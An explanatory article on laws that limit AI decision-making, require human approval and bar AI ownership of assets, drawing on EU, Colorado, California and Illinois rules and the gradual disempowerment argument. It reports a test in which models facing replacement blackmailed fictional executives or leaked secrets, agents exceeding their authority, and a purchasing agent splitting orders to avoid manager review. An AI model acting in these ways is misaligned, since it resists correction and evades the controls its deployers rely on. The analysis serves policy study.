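# Legal limits on AI decision-making, human sign-off, and AI ownership of assets

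## What the three restrictions are and why they are proposed

Three kinds of law would keep consequential power in human hands as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through business and government. The first limits what an AI system may decide, the second requires a person to approve certain decisions before they take effect, and the third bars AI systems from owning property or trading in markets.

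In an invented case that involves all three restrictions, an insurance company uses an AI system to handle its household claims. In a single morning the system refuses a family's claim for a flooded kitchen, pays a plumber's invoice on another claim, and invests part of the company's reserves in shares. No employee reviews any of this beforehand. A legislature could forbid the system to refuse claims, require a claims handler to approve each refusal before it takes effect, or let the system decide and hold the insurer responsible for the result. It has the same options for the payment and the share purchase, and could choose differently for each. Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose roughly this kind of sorting. Under their "traffic light" scheme, contracts would authorise an agent's tasks in stages according to risk. A statute would also list legal acts that nobody may delegate to a machine.

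### The basic concepts

The insurer's system is an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending orders, signing contracts or moving money. Real agents already do business on a small scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025 and told it to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and ended the month at a loss.

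Decision authority is the power to make a decision take effect, as distinct from advising on it. A program that flags the kitchen claim as doubtful and leaves the rest to a claims handler has no decision authority. The agent in the example has it, because its refusal stands unless somebody reverses it. A human is "in the loop" when nothing takes effect until a person approves it, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. At the insurer, the human on the loop might be a supervisor who sees the refusals on a screen after the letters have gone out.

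Limits on AI decision-making and requirements for human sign-off apply at different stages. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the path from the use of an AI system to the resulting harm. It classes limits on automation as a way to avoid the risky use altogether, and human approval as a defence that blocks a bad decision after the system has reached it.

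The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides these duties mainly between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it in its own work. Here the insurer is the deployer, and the provider is the firm that sold it the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that under this division each party lacks information the other holds, and that agents make this old problem worse.

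A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, either a human being or an entity such as a company. Title is legal ownership of an asset, while control is the practical power to use or transfer it. The insurer has title to the shares its agent bought, but the agent controls them for as long as its passwords work. A bar on AI ownership deals with title, so it would not have affected that morning's purchase, because the shares never belonged to the agent. Only a limit on trading or spending would have applied to it.

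The law has practical reasons to require an identifiable owner. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), assets with unclear ownership tend to go unused, lack maintenance and attract fraud, and nobody can borrow against them.

### Who answers for an AI system today

AI systems are generally not legal persons. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that an agent therefore cannot own property, contract in its own right or bear liability, so a court has to trace its acts back to someone who can. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* starts from the same premise. Its final version was published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement's central conclusion is that existing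 English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime.

American law reaches a similar result through the rules on human agents. *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, distinguishes actual authority, which a principal gave, from apparent authority, which the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to believe in. For software, both depend on facts about permissions, credentials and instructions. An insurer that gave its agent access to the bank account and introduced it to suppliers as the payments desk would have trouble disowning the plumber's payment. Baker McKenzie also cites a California statute that seems to reject the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

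The closest thing to an exception is a bill in Argentina, which President Javier Milei announced in June 2026 as a law for "non-human corporations". *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (Pessarini, 2026) describes it as giving legal personality to AI. But according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* (2026), each such company would need a human administrator to oversee it, and the company itself would be liable for damage its AI causes. On that account, the legal person is still the company, as with any other business. The bill was in committee in late September 2026.

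The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls legal personality for AI systems a potentially radical reform in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). It adds that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant the change. Whether AI systems should ever own property is a separate dispute.

### Reasons for restriction

Even if someone is always responsible for what an AI system does, there are several reasons for a legislature to go further, and not all of them support the same rule.

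One reason is the scale of errors. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI decision-makers may sometimes decide much worse than people would, even if they seem better on average. In a hypothetical example, human handlers wrongly refuse 5% of 10,000 valid claims, and an AI agent wrongly refuses 3%. The agent makes 300 mistakes instead of 500, but its mistakes may all fall on the same group, such as everyone who sent in a handwritten invoice, while the handlers' mistakes are scattered. The people in that group would be refused every time until somebody noticed.

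Testing may not catch such a fault. When Anthropic repeated its vending trial with better models and a second agent as "CEO", the shop in its own offices did much better than before. The same system at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This shows that a system that does well in one setting can do badly in another, though it is thin evidence about insurance and concerns models from 2025.

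Accountability is a separate concern from accuracy. Automated steps that may each look minor can together decide someone's job or credit. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, in Solicitors Journal, warns that when no person is involved at the critical step, it becomes unclear who, if anyone, exercised judgment. The Next Web (2026) reported a related objection to Milei's plan from Yuval Noah Harari, a historian. In his view, if no identifiable person has to answer for what a company decides, liability can fall into a gap that company law is supposed to close.

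The rules of attribution already fill much of that gap for compensation, but blame is harder to assign. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer whom Pessarini interviewed, asks how anyone could prove malice or negligence when the decision came from an algorithm with no will. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) answers that courts have long inferred and imputed intent without treating it as a description of what went on inside a mind, and that they can do so again. If this is right, accountability gives only modest support to human approval, and that support comes mainly from being able to ask a named approver for reasons.

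Concern for the dignity of the person affected does not depend on error rates. Even if the refusal was correct, a family that has lost its kitchen may reasonably want to explain its side to someone who can understand it and change the outcome. Some existing laws on automated decisions about individuals reflect this concern. It does not apply to the share purchase, where nobody is waiting to be heard.

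The deployer may also lose control over the system itself. The Law Commission describes a developer's test of 16 advanced models, each placed in a fictitious company with access to email and sensitive information. When the models received information that the company would replace them, or that its objectives now conflicted with theirs, some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to fictional competitors, even when directly instructed not to. The scenario was artificial, but agents have since exceeded their authority in real settings. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got into the AI platform Hugging Face. Restrictions can reduce the money and authority available to a system when it misbehaves, though they cannot make it trustworthy.

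"Loss of control" also has a wider sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) surveys how the term is used and finds that usage is divided. For example, the AI company xAI measures tendencies such as deception in individual models, while other writers use the term to mean a whole civilisation losing control.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for that wider worry. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because individuals and institutions keep following their own incentives, even if no AI system rebels.

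The reasoning starts from the fact that markets and governments mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees it. This is partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order.

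If AI systems do the work instead, institutions need people less, and people are less able to steer them deliberately. Strikers have little leverage over an employer who can replace them with software, and consumers without wages have little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can become less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI systems may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

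Companies that profit from automation can then use the money to influence politics and public opinion, and the looser rules that result bring them further profit. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income can backfire, because citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but control very little. In the worse one, they cannot compete with richer AI-run rivals for land, energy or food.

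Competition drives all of this, because a firm that requires strict human oversight falls behind one that does not. Governments face the same pressure in defence and economic policy.

Kulveit and colleagues list three restrictions among the ways to prevent excessive AI influence: mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, and restrictions on AI ownership of assets or participation in markets. They do not expect these restrictions to hold for long. Each one means giving up something valuable, and the more it gives up, the more a company gains by evading it. Countries that refuse to restrict AI may also grow richer, which could leave the most powerful economies in the countries where people have the least say. The restrictions would be much less effective without international coordination. The paper concludes that limits on AI influence "will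 likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones until a more lasting solution is found. It adds that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for such a solution.

The mechanisms in this chain are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the links between them are. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognise because we have never lived without it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in their account makes matters worse, as if a society would slide towards catastrophe without organising against it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this objection and reply that resistance in one area meets pressure from the others. Jedlička's point still has force, and a law restricting AI decisions would be an example of the opposition he says their account leaves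 out.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI systems, replies more optimistically that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The disagreement is over how much influence that power will give them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence. It adds that dependence on AI need not lead to this loss, which becomes permanent only if people also have no realistic way to recover.

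In the bleaker model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the gains from trade with humans fall to zero once AI no longer depends on them. By the same analysis, laws would protect people if they still bound AI systems at that point. Keeping AI systems bound would be hard, which suggests that restrictions are more useful if they are adopted while people still have leverage.

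Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee that an AI system's output reflects human values. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents, and such teams could win on efficiency while their output drifts away from human values.

### The case against restriction

The most obvious objection is that the restrictions would block good decisions by AI. With the hypothetical figures above, returning all claims to human handlers would produce 200 more wrongful refusals. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI decision-makers could have many benefits, and the limits they describe would last only until a system has proved trustworthy, much as a new drug must pass trials before sale. This answers part of the objection, but only if someone can define what counts as proof that a system is trustworthy.

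Human approval also takes time and adds to wage costs. Reviewing 10,000 claims for ten minutes each takes nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person, and families with valid claims have to wait for review too. An insurer that pays for these reviews has to raise its premiums or accept a smaller profit, while a rival under looser rules doesn't have to do either.

Governments have the same incentive. Milei's office presents the Argentine bill as a way to attract investment, and Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, told CNA that a welcoming regime could give the country a "huge competitive advantage". The bill had not yet attracted any investment, so the size of that advantage is a guess.

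The burden of requiring human approval varies widely between decisions. A refused claim can usually wait a day for a second look, but if a share price lasts only a few seconds, it will change before a person can approve the order. For that kind of trading, requiring human approval amounts to a ban.

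## Choosing and defining the decisions to restrict

A legislature has to choose which decisions matter enough to restrict, then define them so that the law covers only those. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States largely agree on the kinds of decisions that deserve protection, such as decisions about loans, jobs and access to health care. They disagree much more about how large a part a machine must play before the law applies.

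### Tests for selecting a decision

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act sets out what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the Act's list of high-risk systems. The criteria include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily someone could correct the outcome. A drafter also needs to ask how much time there is to decide, whether anyone can see and contest an error, and whether the decision depends on facts or on values.

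Severity is how much a wrong decision harms one person. A family whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a flooded kitchen may go without a kitchen for months, while a plumber whose invoice is wrongly rejected waits a week for his money. The number of people affected is a separate consideration. An insurer that overcharges two million customers by £5 each takes £10 million from them, but no single customer loses enough to complain.

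Some errors are also easier to detect than others. The family gets a refusal letter and can complain. A job applicant whom a ranking program put on page nine may not know the program exists, and a borrower who gets a loan he can't afford is unlikely to object at the time. Under a rule that relies on complaints, wrongful refusals will therefore come to light, but many wrongful approvals will not.

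Many decisions involve both facts and value judgments. An insurer may need to know whether a pipe burst before the policy ran out, and someone can check that answer afterwards. But no accuracy test can show that a system is good at deciding whether it is fair to pay a loyal customer whose policy ran out two days before the damage. Similarly, a credit score predicts how likely an applicant is to default, but someone still has to choose the cut-off by weighing bad loans against good borrowers turned away. People make that choice once for thousands of applicants, so a law concerned with values might do better to require human approval of the cut-off than of every refusal.

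The tests often conflict. Deciding which emergency call gets the next ambulance has severe and irreversible consequences, which is a reason to have a human decide, but someone could die while waiting for approval. Reading a medical scan is just as serious but mostly factual, so if the AI is more accurate, a human veto could make patients worse off. The decisions that affect the most people are also usually the ones for which human review costs the most.

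No formula resolves these conflicts, but it helps to use the tests for different purposes. Severity and the number of people affected are the best guide to whether a decision needs any restriction. Reversibility and visibility help determine when a person should step in. If the people affected will notice a mistake and the deployer can still correct it, an appeal afterwards may be enough. Otherwise, someone should check the decision beforehand, if there is time.

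Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions get this last point partly wrong. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that they presume human review is reasonable when a decision causes a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter. But the company has 45 days after the decision to finish the review, which is late for an irreversible harm.

### Solely automated decisions

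Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies narrowly. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. "Solely" means without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the person reviewing the decision understands the output, has the time and information to judge it, and has the authority to change it.

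In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may take a decision covered by Article 22 only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

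The refusal of the kitchen claim meets this test, since no employee took part and the family lost money it claimed under a contract. The insurer would probably argue that it needs automation to perform the contract. If that argument succeeded, it could keep using the agent but would have to give the family a human hearing on request. Article 22 does not cover the insurer's share purchase, because that decision is not about an individual. It also would not apply to the claim if a handler genuinely reviewed the refusal before the insurer sent it.

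California uses a similar trigger in regulations that take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

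In 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. Member states seem to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise in the Council of the EU appeared to have removed the change, though that draft was only a negotiating text. The proposal mainly concerned when a company may automate a decision, so what counts as a decision, the question SCHUFA addressed, would matter whether or not the change is adopted.

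### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its partners made the lending decisions. When the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

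The judges held that a credit score, a calculated probability of repayment, could count as a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and its preamble uses it broadly enough to include a measure that significantly affects someone. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the score significantly affected OQ, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low.

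Which step counts as the decision determines whose involvement matters. A bank employee may have taken part in the bank's refusal, which would then not be solely automated. But if the decision is the score, the employee's involvement comes too late, because nobody at SCHUFA reviewed the score before it went out.

The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have treated its score as mere preparation and stayed outside Article 22. OQ could not then have demanded details of the automated decision from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank could not have supplied them either, since a lender generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

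The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the judges set no percentage. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. A score that lenders treat as one consideration among several may therefore fall outside the ruling. It is also less clear whether the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own scores. The broad reading of "decision" would still fit, but the worry about a gap would be weaker because the bank holds the information. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court after the ruling to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

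The EU court built on SCHUFA in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

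### Material influence on a decision

Colorado chose a broader trigger. Its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaced that law and applies to technology that "materially influences" the decision. To meet this test, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

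This covers much of the machine advice that Article 22 does not. The draft rules presume material influence when a decision-maker sees a score or ranking of a particular person and the decision is consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

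The technology trade association CCIA (2026) objects that this threshold is significantly lower than California's. It is, but a low threshold is easier to justify when the consequences of crossing it are light, and Colorado's are much lighter than Article 22's. Colorado doesn't prohibit the automated decision. A deployer must give notice beforehand and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. On request, it must also tell the person how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists heavier duties that the legislature dropped from the 2024 law, including annual impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

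The exemptions exclude many decisions that the trigger would otherwise cover. The act covers insurance claims, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado statute on their use of algorithms. The kitchen claim would probably be exempt for that reason, and fraud prevention is exempt too. According to Mondaq, the state's Department of Law also thinks the act does not apply to state and local governments, even though the act lists "essential government services" among the decisions it covers.

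The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but its practical reach was still unsettled in autumn 2026. The department published its latest draft rules on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months to comply, while the privacy group EPIC and its allies wanted stronger rules. Jones Walker reports that a federal court has barred the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period.

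### A list of uses

The AI Act starts with a system's intended use. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system intended for a listed use is normally high-risk, and its provider and deployer have duties such as risk management and human oversight. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027.

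A list lets a provider tell before selling a system whether the law covers it, without knowing how each customer's staff will behave. But harmful uses can fall just outside the wording. For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. An AI agent that refuses home insurance claims isn't on the list, although its decisions may hurt a family more than a slightly higher health premium would.

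The list also catches harmless tools, which is why Article 6(3) contains exemptions. A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system has to fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
- it improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
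- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals stays high-risk whatever its task. Providers assess all other systems themselves and must document the assessment. The exemptions therefore reintroduce much of the argument about influence that a list seems to avoid.

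### One credit score under three laws

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency. A clerk looks at each score before deciding on the loan, and follows it in 98 of 100 cases.

Under Article 22, the clerk's own decisions are solely automated only if the clerk isn't really reviewing them. The figure of 98 isn't enough to establish this because, although people tend to defer to machines, a careful clerk would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

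SCHUFA offers another route, because the agency's score may itself be the decision. That argument depends on how often a low score leads to refusal. If 20 of the 100 applicants score below the cut-off, and the clerk's two departures from the score are both loans to people in that group, a low score leads to refusal in 18 of 20 cases. That is 90%, which is at least close to the "almost all" in the judgment. If only four applicants had scored below the cut-off, the clerk would still agree with the score 98% of the time, but the same two departures would mean that half of the low scorers got their loan, and the score would look much less decisive.

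Colorado law would presume that the score materially influenced the decision in all 98 cases where the two matched. The bank could rebut this presumption by showing that the score was a trivial factor, for example because the clerk independently analysed substantial evidence such as payslips and bank statements. That would be hard to show if the bank buys scores in order to use them. In the version with 20 low scorers, the 18 people refused would be entitled to an explanation and could ask for human review, but they could not demand that the score itself be corrected. The bank could send the notice that federal credit law already requires, as long as the notice also met Colorado's requirements.

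Under the AI Act, the system would be high-risk whether the clerk followed it in 98 cases or 50. Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act's other exemptions don't cover systems that profile people, and credit scoring is profiling, as the EU court accepted in SCHUFA. But the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only to AI systems, and a points table that people wrote by hand may not be one.

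A drafter concerned with credit scoring itself should therefore prefer a list, since a bank can't escape it by changing what the clerk does. A trigger based on the machine's role works better for a drafter who wants to protect people from unreviewed refusals of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought to list, even though it leads to disputes.

### Relabelling a decision as advice

Any law that depends on the machine's role in a decision gives companies a reason to play down that role. SCHUFA did this when it said it only supplied information. A bank can do it by having a clerk sign off on refusals based on a credit score, but this is a real safeguard only if the clerk reviews each case.

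Fixed rules offer a less obvious way to avoid the act. Colorado's first draft, in August 2026, proposed two alternative standards for independent human judgment. According to Byte Back (2026), companies would find it easier to avoid the act under the second. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, backed that standard. It also asked the department to accept documented, consistently applied cut-offs, such as minimum credit scores, as evidence that automation did not materially influence a decision. It argued that such automation merely applies a manual rule more efficiently.

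That is reasonable for a rule such as refusing anyone in bankruptcy, where the software looks up a fact. It is much less reasonable for a credit score. People may have set the cut-off at 600, but a model produced the rejected applicant's score of 590. The October draft nevertheless counts a consistently applied threshold as evidence that can rebut the presumption. On that factor alone, a bank that follows its scores mechanically would be better placed to rebut it than a bank whose clerk exercises judgment about them.

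Summaries are harder to deal with. Colorado's act excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise or organise information for human review. An AI summary of a loan file contains no score, but if it opens with two missed payments and leaves out the applicant's new job, the clerk will probably refuse the loan. The preparatory-work exemption in the AI Act creates the same problem for any listed system that does not profile people.

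The best response is probably to look at what happens after the output arrives, as in SCHUFA. A statute could presume that an output is the decision if the people who receive it depart from it in, say, fewer than one in ten unfavourable cases, whatever the contract or user manual calls it. The deployer would have to keep those figures but should be able to rebut the presumption, because a low rate of departures may only mean that the system is accurate. A company could game the threshold by reversing a few easy refusals each month, so a regulator would need to see which cases the reviewers changed and why.

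## Setting a ceiling on what an AI system may decide

Once a legislature has chosen which decisions to restrict, it must set how much authority an AI system may have over them. It can keep AI out of a decision, let AI approve but not refuse, or forbid people to rely on AI alone. It can also cap the money or time involved, require the system to pass tests, or have its authority expire on a set date. Weapons and financial trading have specialised limits. In civilian life, the clearest examples are recent laws in Illinois and California on therapy, health insurance and dismissals.

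### A ban in therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (*Public Act 104-0054*, 2025), which took effect on 1 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals, such as clinical psychologists and social workers, to provide therapy to the public. These professionals may not let an AI system make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. An AI system may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

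AI may still book appointments, process insurance claims, keep therapy notes and look for trends in anonymised data. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the professional must explain the AI's purpose in writing and get the client's consent before using it for such support. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

The act also forbids a therapist to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". This ban applies even when the therapist makes every decision, so it goes further than limiting what AI may decide. On its face, it rules out software that reads a transcript and warns the therapist about signs of suicidal thinking. California has passed a similar ban for workplace surveillance tools, but National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that California's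 ban has a safety exception.

A ban is fairly easy to enforce once it clearly applies, since nobody has to prove that the chatbot's treatment was bad. Deciding what counts as therapy is harder. The Illinois act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A company could therefore call its chatbot a self-help tool and leave the conversations unchanged, though a court might not accept the label, because the act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health.

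### Approval without refusal in health insurance

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has been in force since January 2025. It applies when a health insurer checks whether the treatment a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

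The insurer can still use AI to analyse requests, provided the tool doesn't rely solely on group data and regulators can inspect it. When the insurer refuses a treatment, it must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The health plan regulator may impose a penalty for each failure, but the act sets no amount. A wilful violation by a health plan is also a crime, according to the bill summary from the California Legislature (2025).

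Some accounts make California's ban on AI health insurance refusals sound weaker than it is. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) describes a ban on refusals made on the sole basis of AI, and Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, also use the word "solely", but the ban has no such qualification. The difference matters if a clinician signs machine refusals without reading them. The insurer could argue under a "solely" rule that a person took part, but the actual wording also requires it to show that the clinician considered each patient's circumstances.

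The act is less clear on whether AI may approve treatment by itself. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and modifying, and the act requires a clinical licence only of people who refuse or change a request. Both points suggest a one-way rule, under which AI may approve treatment but not refuse it. But the act also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and Brown and Grimm take this to include approvals. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both provisions without resolving the conflict. A drafter who wants a one-way rule should state explicitly that AI may approve treatment.

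Such a rule is attractive because a wrongful refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. It also saves clinicians time. West Hawaii Today reports that Californian insurers denied about a quarter of claims in the year before the act took effect. If an AI system could immediately approve 7,500 of 10,000 requests, clinicians would have 2,500 left to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 420 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for all 10,000.

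Nobody would check the 7,500 approvals, and some patients might have surgery they didn't need. In lending, a wrongful approval can do more harm than a wrongful refusal, because it leaves a borrower with a debt he can't repay. A one-way rule also needs a deadline, or an insurer could leave requests unanswered instead of refusing them. SB 1120 generally allows five business days once the insurer has the information it needs, and at most 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat.

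### No dismissal by AI alone

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may use an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee but "shall not rely solely on" it. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, samples of work or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

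Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, AI may still score workers, recommend a dismissal and supply the main reason for it. An employer that relies primarily on the system must tell the employee so in writing and state that a person corroborated the result. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), the act gives workers no right of their own to sue, though they may try to use a separate state law that lets employees enforce the labour code.

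The act doesn't define "primarily", but it puts the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Other legislatures could usefully copy this, because a dismissed worker doesn't have the employer's records.

The corroboration rule is weaker, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner fails for an hour and her productivity score falls. A manager who compares the score with the scanner log will find that the system calculated it correctly, since the mistake is in the log. A safer rule would require at least one source of evidence that the system did not use.

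*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, called the bill the first of its kind in the United States. The bill is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025, which the National Law Review says would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

Newsom also signed bills that protect the judgment of particular professions. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 lets AI advise in hospitals and clinics but not replace a licensed professional's judgment. Another new law bars lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Such rules are easier to write for licensed professions because the law already defines who is qualified to decide. Nobody needs a licence to dismiss an employee, and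 SB 947 accepts any human reviewer.

### Limits on value, duration and scope

A ceiling can also limit what an AI agent can do, whatever kind of decision it makes. Bernardi and colleagues suggest restricting an AI system's access to the resources it needs for a harmful activity, or to the means of carrying it out. For an agent that spends money, this could be a payment account that rejects large orders. The limit should be in the payment system because the agent may not follow an instruction to spend less. Sharma and Pursiainen note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that human oversight under the EU's AI Act includes, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

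Suppose a company lets its AI purchasing agent spend $500 an order and $2,000 a day, and requires a manager to approve anything larger. The company needs ten chairs at $500 each, a $5,000 purchase. The agent orders each chair separately, four on Monday, four on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. Every order is within both limits, so no manager reviews the purchase. The agent may not have been trying to avoid the manager, since it could have tried a smaller order after the payment system rejected a large one.

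The company could add a further limit on total spending, but most versions don't stop the purchase:

| Added limit | What happens to the ten orders |
|---|---|
| $3,000 per calendar week | The agent has to stop after six chairs if it starts on Monday. If it starts on Saturday, it can still buy all ten in three days. |
| $3,000 in any seven days | The purchase takes eight days instead of three. |
| $1,000 per supplier per month | The agent has to stop after two chairs, unless it spreads the orders over five suppliers. |
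| $500 for all orders that meet the same need | The agent has to stop after one chair. |

Only the last limit reliably catches the split order. It has to cover all the company's agents together, or ten agents could each buy one chair. Somebody also has to identify which orders meet the same need, perhaps by assigning a budget code that the agents can't change. Mistakes in grouping the orders are likely, so the company should also keep the seven-day limit, which would hold the loss to $3,000 a week.

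Public purchasing law already deals with this problem. The EU's 2014 procurement directive forbids public bodies from splitting a purchase if the effect is to avoid the directive's rules, unless they have objective reasons. A test based on effect suits software well, because nobody has to prove what the agent intended.

EU payment rules offer another model. A bank may skip the PIN for contactless payments of up to €50 each. It must ask for the PIN again once the payments since the last PIN exceed €150 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. The count restarts when the customer enters the PIN, however many days have passed. If the company's $2,000 limit worked this way, the agent would have to stop after ordering four chairs and wait for a manager to look at the orders.

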